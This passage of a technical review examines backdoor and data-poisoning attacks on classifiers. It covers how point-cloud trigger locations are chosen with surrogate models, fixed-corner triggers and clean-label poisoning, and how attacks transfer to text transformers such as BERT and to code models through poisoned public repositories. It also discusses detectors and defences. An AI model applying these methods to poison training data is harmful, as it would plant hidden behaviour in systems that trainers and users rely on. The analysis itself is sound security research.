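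A well-chosen location can still make the trigger easier to learn. Suppose the inserted material also makes the object look slightly more like the target class, so that x rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The log-odds then start from −4 instead of −5, and w has to reach only 20 instead of 25. This difference may matter when there are few poisoned samples or when training penalises large weights, but with enough training both locations give the same result.

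What a real network learns from clean data about points on other objects can conflict with the change needed to fit the poisoned samples. Some trigger locations may therefore be harder to learn than others, and a surrogate could help the attacker avoid them. Testing whether it does requires experiments that vary the location.

### Signs of the change in trained classifiers

The most direct evidence that poison moves the boundary comes from detection experiments that Xiang and colleagues ran on nine of these poisoned classifiers and nine clean counterparts. For each class, they took ten clean clouds and searched for the closest location where inserting a single point made the classifier mislabel at least nine of the ten. They then tested whether this location was unusually close for any class compared with the same classifier's other classes.

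At the 5% significance level, distance alone flagged seven of the nine poisoned classifiers, but also four of the nine clean ones. The false alarms came from intrinsic backdoors. Xiang and colleagues therefore also measured the distance from the location to the target-class clouds, which tends to be small for an intrinsic backdoor. They also checked whether the best locations for the individual clouds lay in the same direction as the common one. The combined test flagged eight of the nine poisoned classifiers and none of the clean ones, and it identified the attacker's target class in all eight. It narrowly missed the attack from sofa to monitor, with a p-value of 0.054.

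Poisoning leaves a recognisable trace near the source class, and a single point can be enough to reveal it even though the attacker trained the network with 32. The trace can also appear for classes the attacker did not poison. In the PointNet poisoned to label night stands as tables, a second class also had an abnormally high score with "table" as its target.

The search could find a different location in each classifier, so the tests compare the classifiers' most vulnerable locations rather than the same location before and after poisoning. They therefore do not show how the clean classifiers respond to the attacker's own trigger.

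Other evidence suggests that the change is concentrated around the location used in training. *STONE* (2025), which describes a backdoor attack with triggers at fixed positions, poisoned 2% of a training set with a sphere of points at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and achieved an ASR of nearly 100%. It then moved the same sphere at test time to six other positions along the line towards the origin. The ASR was lower at all six and generally fell as the sphere moved farther away. According to the coordinates, these positions were 0.21 to 1.21 from the original, which doesn't match the paper's listed distances of 0.17 to 0.87. A poisoned network therefore doesn't simply learn to assign every point cloud with an extra cluster to the target class.

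This dependence on position shows only that the trigger must appear at test time where the attacker placed it in training. The same would be true of a location drawn at random, so the dependence is not evidence that choosing the location with a surrogate works better.

### Fifty random locations

To test the choice of location, Xiang and colleagues ran 50 more attacks from chair to toilet, using the regular grid of points. For each, they drew a random point around the origin and scaled its coordinates so that its average distance to the chairs matched the optimised location's. They then poisoned the training data and trained a victim as before. The best of the 50 attacks had an ASR of 91.0%, compared with 94.0% for the optimised location. Most did clearly worse, and some had a low ASR.

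With 100 test chairs, 94.0% and 91.0% differ by three chairs. The standard error of the higher rate is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 100) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points, so the gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in one of the two numbers. Both victims received the same chairs, which could make the comparison more precise, but not by enough. The clearest possible result would be that the optimised location succeeded on the same 91 chairs and on three more. If the two locations were equally good, all three of those chairs would favour the optimised one with probability 1/8. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the optimised location is better than the best random one.

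But an attacker who picks one location at random does not get the best of 50. It is fairer to compare the optimised location with a typical random one, and the evidence for that comparison is stronger. If the optimised location were just another draw from the same population, it would have a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of ranking first among the 51. This calculation needs no assumption about the size of the test set or the spread of the ASRs. The ranking also implies, with 95% confidence, that no more than roughly 6% of random locations at this distance would equal or exceed the measured 94.0%.

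The 91.0% probably also overestimates that location's true success rate, because it is the largest of 50 noisy measurements, and the largest tends to be too high by chance. The optimised location was not selected for its measured ASR, so its 94.0% does not have this bias. The true gap may therefore be larger than three points.

The main limit of the test is that it covers only one class pair and one cluster shape. The 94.0% ASR is for the PointNet victim, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. With the same location and shape, the ASR was 97.0% on PointNet++ and 91.0% on DGCNN, but there are no random-location results to compare these with. So even if the surrogate found an unusually good location for another PointNet, the experiment cannot show that the location is unusually good for a network that combines each point with its neighbours.

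Repeating the test on DGCNN would probably require more than one victim model per location. At the optimised chair location, the four shapes had ASRs of 94%, 93%, 94% and 93% on PointNet, and 91%, 87%, 96% and 92% on DGCNN. The nine-point spread on DGCNN is three times the gap between the optimised location and the best random one, and may come partly from the shapes and partly from chance in training or testing.

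The random locations also matched the optimised one only in average distance. Some might lie inside a chair's outline, for example between its legs, where existing points are more likely to exceed an inserted point on every feature, so that max pooling discards it. Searching with a surrogate steers the trigger away from such places, which could account for much of the surrogate's advantage. That part of the advantage would come from general properties of chairs and max pooling, and wouldn't show that the surrogate had found a place where the victim is especially likely to output "toilet".

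### Raising the threshold

Xiang and colleagues also varied ε, the required rise in the surrogate's mean target posterior. They again used the chair-to-toilet pair, now with random points inside a ball, and tried six values between 0.005 and 0.2. The ASR was 89% at 0.005 and generally increased with ε. They take this to support their intuition that a backdoor is easier to learn when the trigger pushes source-class clouds closer to the target class.

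However, a larger ε also moved the location farther from the chair. An isolated cluster is more likely to exceed the existing points on some feature, so distance alone could make a trigger easier to learn. The ASR would then rise with ε even if the surrogate's target posterior contained no useful information. Separating the two explanations would require comparing each of the six locations with random ones at the same distance from the chair.

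The test with 50 random locations compares the optimised location with others equally far from the chairs, at a single value of ε. The optimised location came first, which is some evidence that distance is not all that matters. But we do not know how much of the increase across the six values of ε comes from distance.

The effect of ε is small. The largest value is 40 times the smallest, yet the ASR could rise by at most 11 points, from 89% to 100%. With 100 chairs, the standard error at 89% is about three points. If the surrogate's posterior strongly determined how well the victim learns the trigger, the difference should have been larger, unless 15 poisoned samples are enough to teach the victim almost any trigger location that passes the search.

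Comparing optimised and random locations with fewer poisoned samples could reveal a benefit from optimising the location. In the example with floating material, a good location shortens the distance that training must cover, which should matter most when there are barely enough poisoned samples for the attack to work. Xiang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned samples only at optimised locations, and they compared optimised with random locations only when using all 15 samples.

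### What the experiments left fixed

In all 36 attacks, the surrogate was a PointNet trained on a random part of the benchmark that also supplied the victim's data. Xiang and colleagues varied the victim's architecture, the classes and the shape of the cluster, but not the surrogate's architecture or the size and source of its training data. We therefore can't tell from the results how small a surrogate's dataset can be before the chosen location gets worse, or whether using a DGCNN surrogate would have produced better locations for DGCNN victims.

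The experiments also used a single surrogate per dataset. A second one, trained on another 1,000 clouds or from other starting weights, might have produced quite different trigger locations. If those locations led to the same attack success rate, that would show the attack can succeed even when the best location differs between surrogates.

The comparison between evasion and backdoor attacks also changes two things at once. The evasion points are placed individually and tested on a clean victim, while the backdoor points form a common cluster and are tested on a poisoned victim. One control would be to insert the backdoor cluster into test clouds and give them to the clean victim. The difference between its error rate and the poisoned victim's ASR would measure how much the poisoning adds. Judging by the evasion results, the clean victim would probably assign few of these clouds to the target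 class, but the intrinsic backdoors found in some clean classifiers are a reason to check.

Another control would test whether the best location depends on the target class. An experimenter could use the surrogate to find the best location for turning chairs into bathtubs, then poison the victim with chairs that have the trigger there but are labelled "toilet". If this worked as well as the location found for toilets, the surrogate's "toilet" posterior would be irrelevant, and the search would only be finding where models detect inserted points in general.

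The high ASR on PointNet++ and DGCNN shows that these networks learned the trigger at the locations they were given, but they might have learned it at many others. It therefore does not show that the surrogate's choice of location transferred. The most direct way to measure how the surrogate's errors affect the attack would be to run the search on the clean victim. An attacker could not do this, but an experimenter could, and could then poison one victim at the location found with the surrogate and another at the location found with the clean victim. If the two attacks had the same ASR at the same distance from the object, the differences between the two models' decision boundaries would not have mattered in practice.

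## Whether the location needs a surrogate at all

A trigger location can help a backdoor attack in two ways. Points inserted there may push an input toward the target class even before any poisoning, for instance because target-class objects tend to have points in the same place. The location may also make the trigger easy to learn, which happens if every poisoned sample has the inserted cluster in the same place, hardly any clean input has something similar there, and the network keeps the inserted points instead of discarding them. A surrogate trained on clean data estimates the first effect, but the attacker may be able to find an easily learned location just by looking at a few point clouds.

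### Two locations beside a chair

The chair-to-toilet attack could place its trigger at either of two invented locations. P is under the seat, where a toilet has its base, and Q is in the air beside the backrest, where neither chairs nor toilets have points. Adding a point at P raises a clean classifier's "toilet" posterior from 0.003 to 0.05, well above the search's threshold of 0.023. But many ordinary chairs also have points there, from crossbars or a solid base, and are labelled "chair". Adding a point at Q leaves the posterior at 0.003, so the search would reject Q, even though the only chairs with a cluster there are the attacker's 15 poisoned ones.

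An evasion attacker should prefer P, because without poisoning only the push counts. For a backdoor attacker, suppose that chairs and toilets are the only classes and that the victim learns the exact class frequencies in its training data. Its odds of "toilet" against "chair" for a triggered chair z are then

odds(z) = o(z) + (nₚ/nₛ) · q(z)/f(z).

Here o(z) is the odds in the clean data alone, nₚ is the number of poisoned samples and nₛ the number of clean chairs. The densities q(z) and f(z) measure how common inputs like z are among the poisoned samples and among the clean chairs. The term o(z) is the push, and the other term measures how distinctive the trigger is. With 15 poisoned samples and about 800 clean chairs, nₚ/nₛ is 0.019.

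| | Location P | Location Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean odds of "toilet", o(z) | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| q(z)/f(z) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Contribution of the poisoned samples | 0.19 | 188 |
| Victim's "toilet" posterior | 0.19 | 0.995 |

The attack fails at P, which the surrogate-based search selects, and works at Q, which it rejects. The formula also shows that the search's threshold is a weak requirement. The label changes once the odds exceed 1, and raising the clean posterior from 0.003 to 0.023 lowers the ratio q(z)/f(z) that must be exceeded by only 2%, from 53.2 to 52.1.

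A real network fits a fairly smooth function rather than learning a separate frequency for every input, so a small push can shorten the distance that training has to cover, as in the earlier example with floating material. The formula therefore probably understates the value of the push, especially with few poisoned samples.

### Trigger direction and the density of clean data

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) analyses triggers that add the same vector to every input. In its theory, the most effective vector of a given length points in the direction in which the density of the clean data falls fastest.

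The formula for the odds shows why. Suppose the source class follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ along the trigger's direction, and the trigger shifts each input by a. For a source input that starts at the class mean,

q(z)/f(z) = e^(a²/(2σ²)).

Suppose the trigger has length a = 2, and there are 15 poisoned samples, 800 clean ones, and no push. In a direction with σ = 1, the ratio is 7.4 and the target posterior is 0.12. In a direction with σ = 0.5, the ratio is 2,981 and the posterior is 0.98. The better direction is the one in which clean inputs vary less, whether or not it leads toward the target class.

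This condition depends on the distribution of the clean data, not on any classifier's decision boundary. An attacker whose data share the trainer's distribution could apply it without training a surrogate, and a difference in architecture would not affect it. A small dataset would still limit how accurately the attacker could apply it. With 25 clouds, the estimated standard deviation along a given direction has an error of about 14%. But a cloud has thousands of coordinates, and 25 samples show no variation in most directions.

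For an inserted cluster, the attacker can simply count how many clean chairs already have points near the location. If none of 90 chairs does, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3.3% of the trainer's chairs do. That could still be 26 of 800, more than the 15 poisoned ones, although a few points on a chair leg are not the same as a dense ball. In most of the empty space around an object, practically no clean cloud has such a ball, so q(z)/f(z) should be very large there. If so, many locations should work without being optimised.

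### Triggers placed by a fixed rule

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *PointBA*, put the trigger near a corner of the space without searching for a location. They scaled every cloud to fit a unit cube and inserted a sphere of radius 0.05 centred at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05). They poisoned 5% of the training set, choosing clouds at random from all classes except the target. Across three datasets and four networks, the attack success rate was between 97% and 100%.

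The sphere's exact position hardly mattered either, since the attack worked about as well when its position and size varied at random from cloud to cloud.

In *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024) repeated the fixed-sphere attack at the same poisoning rate on six networks, including two transformers. The attack success rate was at least 98.4% on ModelNet40 and at least 93.1% on KITTI.

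Shan, Lian and Wang (2025), in *One-to-N Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Spherical Trigger*, needed several locations because they trained one network with several backdoors, each with its own target class. They placed the spheres as far apart as possible because a sphere too close to another target's training location can activate the wrong backdoor. This rule doesn't use the target classes or any classifier's output. For four targets, it puts two spheres near opposite corners of the cube and the other two near the midpoints of opposite edges.

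The table compares these results on ModelNet40 with the averages that Xiang and colleagues achieved at locations chosen with a surrogate.

| Attack | Choice of location | Training data poisoned | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Surrogate | 0.17% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Fixed corner | 5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Ning and colleagues, repeating the fixed-corner attack | Fixed corner | 5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
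| Shan and colleagues, one sphere per target | Maximum spacing | 1%, shared by four targets | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.5% |

A high ASR doesn't require a surrogate. But the table doesn't show that a corner is as good as an optimised location, because the poisoning rates are so different. On ModelNet40, 5% of the training set is about 492 clouds, 33 times the 15 that Xiang and colleagues used. That is only about 13 clouds from each of 39 classes, but all 492 share one trigger and one label, so the network can learn a single rule from them.

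The 1% that Shan and colleagues poisoned is about 98 clouds, or 24 to 25 per target. They also tested PointNet with 0.3%, or about seven clouds per target on ModelNet40. At that rate, the mean ASR reached 90% on some datasets and stayed above 50% in the hardest setting. For comparison, Xiang and colleagues kept the ASR above 80% for three class pairs using eight poisoned clouds and optimised trigger locations.

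The optimised locations seem to do better at this budget, but the attack with fixed locations also had a harder task. Each of its spheres had about 10 points, while Xiang and colleagues inserted 32, of which about 16 remained after the trainer's sampling. The fixed-location attack also had to work on clouds from every class instead of one, and the network had to learn four triggers. Any of these differences could explain its lower ASR.

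Shan and colleagues also report slightly too favourable rates, because they selected the version of each network with the highest sum of clean accuracy and ASR. A trainer who doesn't know the trigger could not do this. For PointNet on ModelNet10, a ten-class subset of ModelNet40, selecting by clean accuracy alone lowers the mean ASR from 95.6% to 94.2%.

The results for individual targets might contain some evidence about location. On ModelNet40, the second target had the lowest ASR on all three networks, at 90.5%, 91.8% and 93.5%. But each target had its own location, so the lower ASR could equally be due to the location or the class.

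Later studies that use the attack by Xiang and colleagues as a baseline don't settle whether the location needs a surrogate. Lan and colleagues ran the attack only at optimised locations. Ning and colleagues treat it and the fixed sphere as the same "ball trigger" and ran only the fixed version. A fair comparison would put the fixed sphere on the same 15 chairs, with the same number of points and the same target class. The closest test tried 50 random locations, most of which did clearly worse than the optimised one. That test used only 15 poisoned clouds, so the two sets of results are compatible, because location may matter when poisoned samples are scarce and stop mattering when there are hundreds.

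### When the poisoned samples keep their true labels

Li, Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that keeps the sphere in the same corner but makes the trigger much harder to learn. The attacker adds the sphere only to clouds of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so a trainer who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. The poisoned tables, for example, are real tables. Because the network can label them correctly from their shape, training does little to make it learn the sphere.

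To weaken the competing evidence, they rotated each poisoned cloud by up to 25°. They chose the rotation with a classifier trained on clean data, so that the cloud's features moved as far as possible from those of other clouds in its class. These are the results for PointNet++ on ModelNet10, with half of the target class poisoned:

| Rotation of the poisoned clouds | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8% |
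| Random | 40.2% |
| Chosen with the clean classifier | 53.8% |

Rotation more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR), although the sphere's location stayed the same. The clean classifier helped make the trigger the easiest thing to learn from the poisoned clouds, rather than helping find a location that pushes inputs toward the target class. Even a random rotation gave more than half of the improvement.

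A conspicuous location is enough only if using the trigger there helps the network predict the training labels. It does in the attack by Xiang and colleagues, because the poisoned chairs are labelled "toilet".

### Using a surrogate to measure ease of learning

An attacker can also measure directly how easily a trigger is learned, by training a surrogate on data they have poisoned. Ning and colleagues do this for a trigger that has no location. They leave the points where they are and add the same shift to another property of some points, such as the strength of the laser's reflection. For each candidate shift, they train a network on the poisoned data for a few passes and measure its loss on the poisoned clouds, with a penalty for large shifts. They rely on previous evidence that early training results predict final ones.

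The same method could compare trigger locations by how well a network learns the trigger at each one, which is what the attacker wants to know. The search by Xiang and colleagues measures only a clean network's response. However, the rehearsal method needs a new training run for every location, whereas Xiang and colleagues train one surrogate and can then try up to 30,000 locations per class pair. Ning and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new candidate based on the results so far and needs relatively few trials.

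A rehearsal would not remove the difference between surrogate and victim. The surrogate's architecture and the amount of clean data both affect how easily the surrogate learns a trigger. With only 90 clean chairs, 15 poisoned ones would be one in seven of all chairs, compared with about one in 54 in the trainer's data. To keep the proportion the same, the attacker would have to poison only one or two chairs, and the result would then depend heavily on which chairs they picked.

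### Moving a trigger after training

In images, a trigger may need to appear in the same place at test time as in training, even if no place is better than another. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and poisoned some of the images with a 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner. The ASR was 100% when the square was in the same corner at test time, but fell below 50% when they moved the square by two or three pixels. Flipping the whole image from left to right reduced the ASR to about 1%.

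This experiment concerns whether the trigger stays in the same position between training and test, which can matter to an attacker who can't place a real object precisely. It doesn't help anyone choose a corner, because a square in any other corner might be just as sensitive to being moved.

They also found that the attacker can remove the sensitivity by randomly flipping, shrinking and shifting the poisoned images during training. The ASR was then 100% on ordinary test images and on flipped or shrunken ones. The network had learned to respond to the square over a range of positions. Like the result with randomly shifted spheres in point clouds, this suggests that a network trained on enough poisoned samples doesn't need one exact location.

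### Conspicuous places in images

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, compared trigger locations. They put a coloured square in the middle or one of the four corners of an image, in both training and test, and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training data. They trained 11,120 backdoored networks, varying the square's size and colour, the dataset and the architecture, and also using two other kinds of trigger.

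The best position for the trigger depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small squares worked equally well in every corner and worse in the middle, where they overlap the object. Position made no noticeable difference on these two datasets once the square was 8% as wide as the image. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, the middle was much better and squares in the corners mostly failed. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because the objects in TinyImageNet are generally not centred.

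A trigger's success depends heavily on its contrast with the background. A black square in the corner of an MNIST image did badly because the background is also black, while a white square in the same corner worked. An attacker can predict this by looking at a few images. It is harder to predict that corner triggers fail on TinyImageNet, so a trial run on poisoned data might be useful there. None of these comparisons requires estimating how far the square pushes an image toward the target class.

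### Whether the network keeps the trigger

A network can discard a trigger that a person would easily notice. Abad and colleagues experimented with networks pretrained on another dataset, and kept most of the layers frozen during the poisoned training. With AlexNet, an older image network, the ASR was close to 0% when only the last layer was trained. The backdoor began to work once the whole group of final layers was trained. If frozen layers discard the trigger, the layers after them can't learn to associate it with the target label, however many poisoned samples there are.

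Frozen layers could make a surrogate unusually informative. If the attacker knows which public network the trainer will start from, they can check whether the trigger survives the frozen layers by testing it on an exact copy of them. Xiang and colleagues assume the victim learns from scratch, so their attacker has no such copy. Their attacker can see which inserted points survive max pooling in a PointNet surrogate, but the victim's features may differ.

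In face recognition, one trigger location failed for a similar reason. Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested wearable triggers, including sunglasses, bandanas and earrings. Earrings did badly, which they attribute to position, since the networks rely mainly on features of the face itself and earrings hang beside it. A clean surrogate could reveal this without giving any information about the target person, because it only has to show which parts of the image affect its output.

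### Important and unimportant features in a graph

In an experiment on graphs, a trigger worked better in the parts of the input that affect the model's prediction least, although the face results might suggest using the parts that affect it most. Xu, Abad and Picek (2023), in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, used two citation networks of scientific papers. Each paper has a list of features that record which of 1,433 words it contains, or which of 3,703 in the second network. A graph neural network predicts a paper's topic from its own features and those of the papers linked to it. The trigger overwrites 5% of a paper's features, which is about 72 in the first network and 185 in the second.

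Xu and colleagues ranked each paper's features by their importance to a clean network's prediction. They put the trigger in either the most or the least important features and poisoned 10% of the training papers. Triggers in the least important features generally worked better, sometimes by a wide margin.

A trigger placed in the most important features has to compete with what the network learns from those features in all the clean papers. Xu and colleagues found signs of this. In one case, the network with the trigger in the important features recognised the original pattern as well as the trigger, and the attack failed even though the network had located the trigger correctly. If all that mattered were pushing a paper away from its true topic, we might expect the important features to work better, since overwriting them removes the evidence for that topic and should make the paper easier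 to move to another.

The face and graph results are compatible if a good location has to meet two conditions. The network must detect the trigger there, and that part of the input should not already have a strong meaning in clean data. An earring may fail the first condition. In the graph networks, even unimportant words enter the calculation, so they can meet both.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about surrogates. Xu and colleagues took the importance ranking from the same clean network that they then trained further on poisoned data, so there was no separate surrogate whose decision boundaries could differ from the victim's. The ranking also measures how much a location matters to the true class, not how much a trigger there would favour the target class. A location could be unimportant for recognising a chair and still raise the posterior for "toilet".

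### Searching on the victim itself

A defender who has the finished classifier can search for trigger locations on it directly. The detector by Xiang and colleagues uses almost the same search as their attack, with the same rule for adjusting the weight on distance. But its requirement is much stricter, because the inserted point has to change the labels of most clouds, not just raise a posterior slightly.

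The detector accepts any wrong label and takes the most frequent one as the suspected target. With 40 classes, this requires 40 searches instead of one for each of the 1,560 ordered pairs. It also avoids searching for pairs that may have no good location. Xiang and colleagues warn that for many pairs, there may be no location reasonably close to the objects where a point moves most of them into the chosen class. For such a pair, a single nearby point can't produce a high ASR by itself, so a high ASR has to come mostly from training on the poisoned samples.

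The exceptions are the "intrinsic backdoors" in classifiers that nobody has poisoned. In the clearest example, a clean PointNet++, one class had a location so close to its objects that the p-value based on distance alone was 0.000008. When the test also considered how close the location was to objects of the wrong class, the p-value rose to 0.99. This fits the idea that intrinsic backdoors arise between similar classes, since the added point then lies where objects of the other class have points anyway. Such a location resembles P in the chair example, but with a push strong enough to change the label.

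Similar classes may also explain why the defence by Lan and colleagues failed on one class pair. The defence removes one eighth of the space at a time, classifies what is left, and infers the true label from the pattern of predictions. On seven of eight class pairs, no more than 14% of triggered clouds still received the attacker's label. For cars that the attacker wanted classified as plants, the figure was 94% on PointNet, 76% on PointNet++ and 63% on DGCNN. On PointNet, it was only 6% with flower pots as the target and 18% with bathtubs.

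Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to an overlap between cars and plants in PointNet's features. If they are right, the network may classify a car with some points missing as a plant even without a trigger. But they optimised the trigger location separately for each pair, so the location could also be responsible. Part of a cluster near the centre, where the dividing planes meet, would remain whichever eighth the defence removes.

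An attacker could look for intrinsic backdoors on a surrogate and might not need to poison anything if the victim had the same ones. Results from clean classifiers give some reason to doubt that it would. Xiang and colleagues trained seven clean PointNets with the same settings, and the p-values based on distance alone ranged from 0.016 to 0.36, with only two below 0.05. Some of this variation may come from the ten clouds per class used in the test and from the random starts of the search. Still, if one clean PointNet has a conspicuous intrinsic backdoor and another with the same architecture and settings does not, a surrogate trained on a ninth of the data is an unreliable guide to the victim's intrinsic backdoors.

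## What happens when surrogate and victim differ more

The point-cloud experiments did not vary the surrogate, but several studies of backdoor attacks on text, images and program code did. Most of them use the surrogate to choose something other than the trigger's location, such as which samples to poison, which classes to confuse or what the trigger looks like.

### Choosing samples with another architecture

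*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) uses a surrogate to choose which samples to poison. In one of its attacks, the attacker inserts a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this movie", into film reviews of the target class and leaves the labels unchanged. As with the point clouds that kept their true labels, the network can fit these labels without learning the trigger, so the attacker looks for reviews whose own words are poor evidence for their label. The surrogate computes the probability of the target class for every review in that class, and the attacker poisons the reviews with the lowest probabilities, up to 2% of the training data.

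They tried four architectures as both surrogate and victim. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text word by word, and they trained theirs from scratch. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are transformers that come pretrained on large text collections. These are the ASRs on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews:

| Surrogate | LSTM victim | BERT victim | RoBERTa victim | DistilBERT victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
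| None (random reviews) | 13.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 12.3% |
| LSTM | 15.7% | 44.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| BERT | 16.0% | 62.0% | 90.3% | 73.7% |
| RoBERTa | 19.3% | 84.7% | 86.3% | 73.7% |
| DistilBERT | 21.3% | 72.3% | 91.0% | 78.0% |

Using the same architecture for surrogate and victim gave no clear advantage. Among the three transformers, the ASR averaged 75% when the architectures matched and 81% when they differed. The LSTM was the worst surrogate for every victim, including itself, although the differences between surrogates were small when the LSTM was the victim. When RoBERTa was the victim, choosing reviews with the LSTM worked no better than choosing them at random.

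This may be because the LSTM is a weaker classifier. Without poisoning, its accuracy on IMDB is 86.3%, compared with 91.9% to 93.0% for the transformers. A weak classifier gives low posteriors to many reviews that a better one classifies easily, and poisoning those reviews does little to make a transformer rely on the trigger. Islam and Shihavuddin's poorly fitted surrogate had a similar effect.

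On SST2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, the LSTM surrogate did much better, with an ASR of 81% on BERT and 98% on DistilBERT. Its ASR on RoBERTa was 0%, possibly because training failed. When Kirci and Gursoy poisoned random SST2 sentences, RoBERTa also had an ASR of 0%, and its clean accuracy was 49.9%, no better than guessing between two labels. They report one ASR per pair of models with no measure of spread, so small differences between the transformers mean little.

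These surrogates learned from the victim's own training set, so only the architecture differed. They also assessed only ordinary reviews, on which two models are more likely to agree than on reviews with a trigger.

### Choosing classes with another architecture

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, studied image backdoors with one trigger and several target classes. The attacker divides the source classes into groups, and the trigger is meant to send each group to a different target. The victim model therefore has to recognise the original class as well as the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to learn. Earlier attacks chose each class's target at random or used the next class in the list.

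Wang and colleagues use a surrogate to choose the groups. They average its internal features over the images of each class and measure the distances between these averages. They put classes that are close together, such as cats and dogs, in the same group, and assign each group a target class far away from it.

The test of different surrogates always used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the victim, with five target classes. The surrogate was a ResNet-18, a VGG16 or a MobileNetV2, all convolutional networks, trained with either stochastic gradient descent or Adam. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, the surrogate that matched the victim gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 73.0%. The other five gave between 69.7% and 74.5%, and the loss from a mismatch was no larger at higher poisoning rates. In a separate experiment at 0.2%, random targets gave 50.7%. Choosing the targets therefore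 added about 22 points with the matching surrogate and about 19 with the worst one.

The choice may be easy to get right. Ten classes have only 45 pairwise distances, and any network that classifies CIFAR-10 well will probably place cats closer to dogs than to trucks. The surrogates also learned from the original training images. A transformer surrogate would have been a harder test, because transformers' class regions differed considerably from those of convolutional networks in Somepalli and colleagues' comparison.

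Even when surrogate and victim had the same architecture, the surrogate's distances predicted the ASR only roughly. Wang and colleagues trained victims with 200 random mappings into two groups and scored how compact and well separated the groups were. This score correlated with the ASR at 0.51, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The rest must come from factors such as the choice of targets or chance in training, which a closer match between surrogate and victim would not remove.

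### Choosing a location with another architecture

*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does use a surrogate to choose the trigger's location. The attack is on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. In the paper's street scenes, a trigger can make the network label a car's pixels as "person" or "road". The attacker trains a surrogate on similar images and searches for the trigger shape, size, position, number and opacity that most reduce the surrogate's loss on the labels the attacker wants. Like the location search by Xiang and colleagues, this search favours triggers that push a clean network towards the target.

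Zhang and colleagues assume that the surrogate can learn decision boundaries similar to the victim's. They also assume that the attacker knows which architectures are common for the task and uses one of them.

Repeating the search with three surrogate architectures, PSPNet, DeepLabV3 and ConvNeXt-T, led to largely the same choices, typically a single circle or triangle at the centre of the object and one eighth of its width. If two surrogates lead to exactly the same trigger, the victim receives the same poisoned data, so differences between the surrogates' decision boundaries have no effect on the attack success rate. This robustness is useful, but it is easier to achieve when the search picks from a short list than when a trigger can go anywhere in space.

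The position did matter to the victim, although how much depended on the attack. These are the ASRs for a ConvNeXt-T victim:

| Trigger position | Car labelled as person | Car labelled as road |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the car | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Random place on the car | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| Random place outside the car | 90.2% | 70.1% |

For the attack that makes cars disappear into the road, placing the trigger at the centre gave an ASR 24 points higher than placing it outside the car. A badly placed trigger can therefore reduce the ASR even though the victim trains on poisoned samples. But an attacker could easily guess that the trigger should go on the car, so the experiment does not show that an attacker needs a surrogate to find this location.

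The surrogates agreed less well when Zhang and colleagues used them to rank pairs of classes by the distance between the classes' features. PSPNet and DeepLabV3 gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.998 and 19 of the 20 closest pairs in common. ConvNeXt-T shared only 13 of its 20 closest pairs with each of them, and the correlations were 0.79 and 0.78. An attacker who picked a pair from the top of the list could therefore choose a different one if they changed the surrogate.

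The two image attacks also use such distances in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues choose source and target classes that are close together because they expect similar classes to need less poisoning. Wang and colleagues choose targets far from their source classes because they expect nearby classes to interfere with learning the backdoor. Their single trigger has to produce different labels for different classes, which may explain why distance helps their attack. An attacker can measure the distances accurately on a surrogate and still choose poorly by applying the wrong rule. The location search carries the same risk, since its rule is also an assumption about training.

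### Learning from a different dataset

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests surrogates trained on different data from the victim's. Each victim model either suggests names for Python functions or summarises them. The trigger consists of altered variable names. For each code sample, the attacker searches for variable names that push a clean surrogate towards a chosen output, such as the function name "load_data", then contributes the altered code to public repositories.

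The STAB paper trained a surrogate and a victim on each of three collections of Python code, giving nine surrogate-victim pairs. The victim models were PLBART and CodeT5. The paper compared its attack, STAB, with an earlier one, AFRAIDOOR, poisoning 5% of the victim's data by default. The table shows each attack's average success rate (ASR) over the three pairs trained on the same collection and over the six trained on different ones.

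| Task and victim | AFRAIDOOR, same data | AFRAIDOOR, different data | STAB, same data | STAB, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names, PLBART | 83.5% | 75.9% | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| Function names, CodeT5 | 84.0% | 76.9% | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Summaries, PLBART | 86.4% | 78.3% | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| Summaries, CodeT5 | 86.7% | 78.9% | 87.5% | 86.2% |

With the same data, the two attacks worked about equally well. With a different dataset, AFRAIDOOR lost seven to eight points on average, and 14 in the worst combination. STAB lost about one point on average and never much more than two.

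Chang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how they train the surrogate. Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low loss L(θ). Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

Each training step first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

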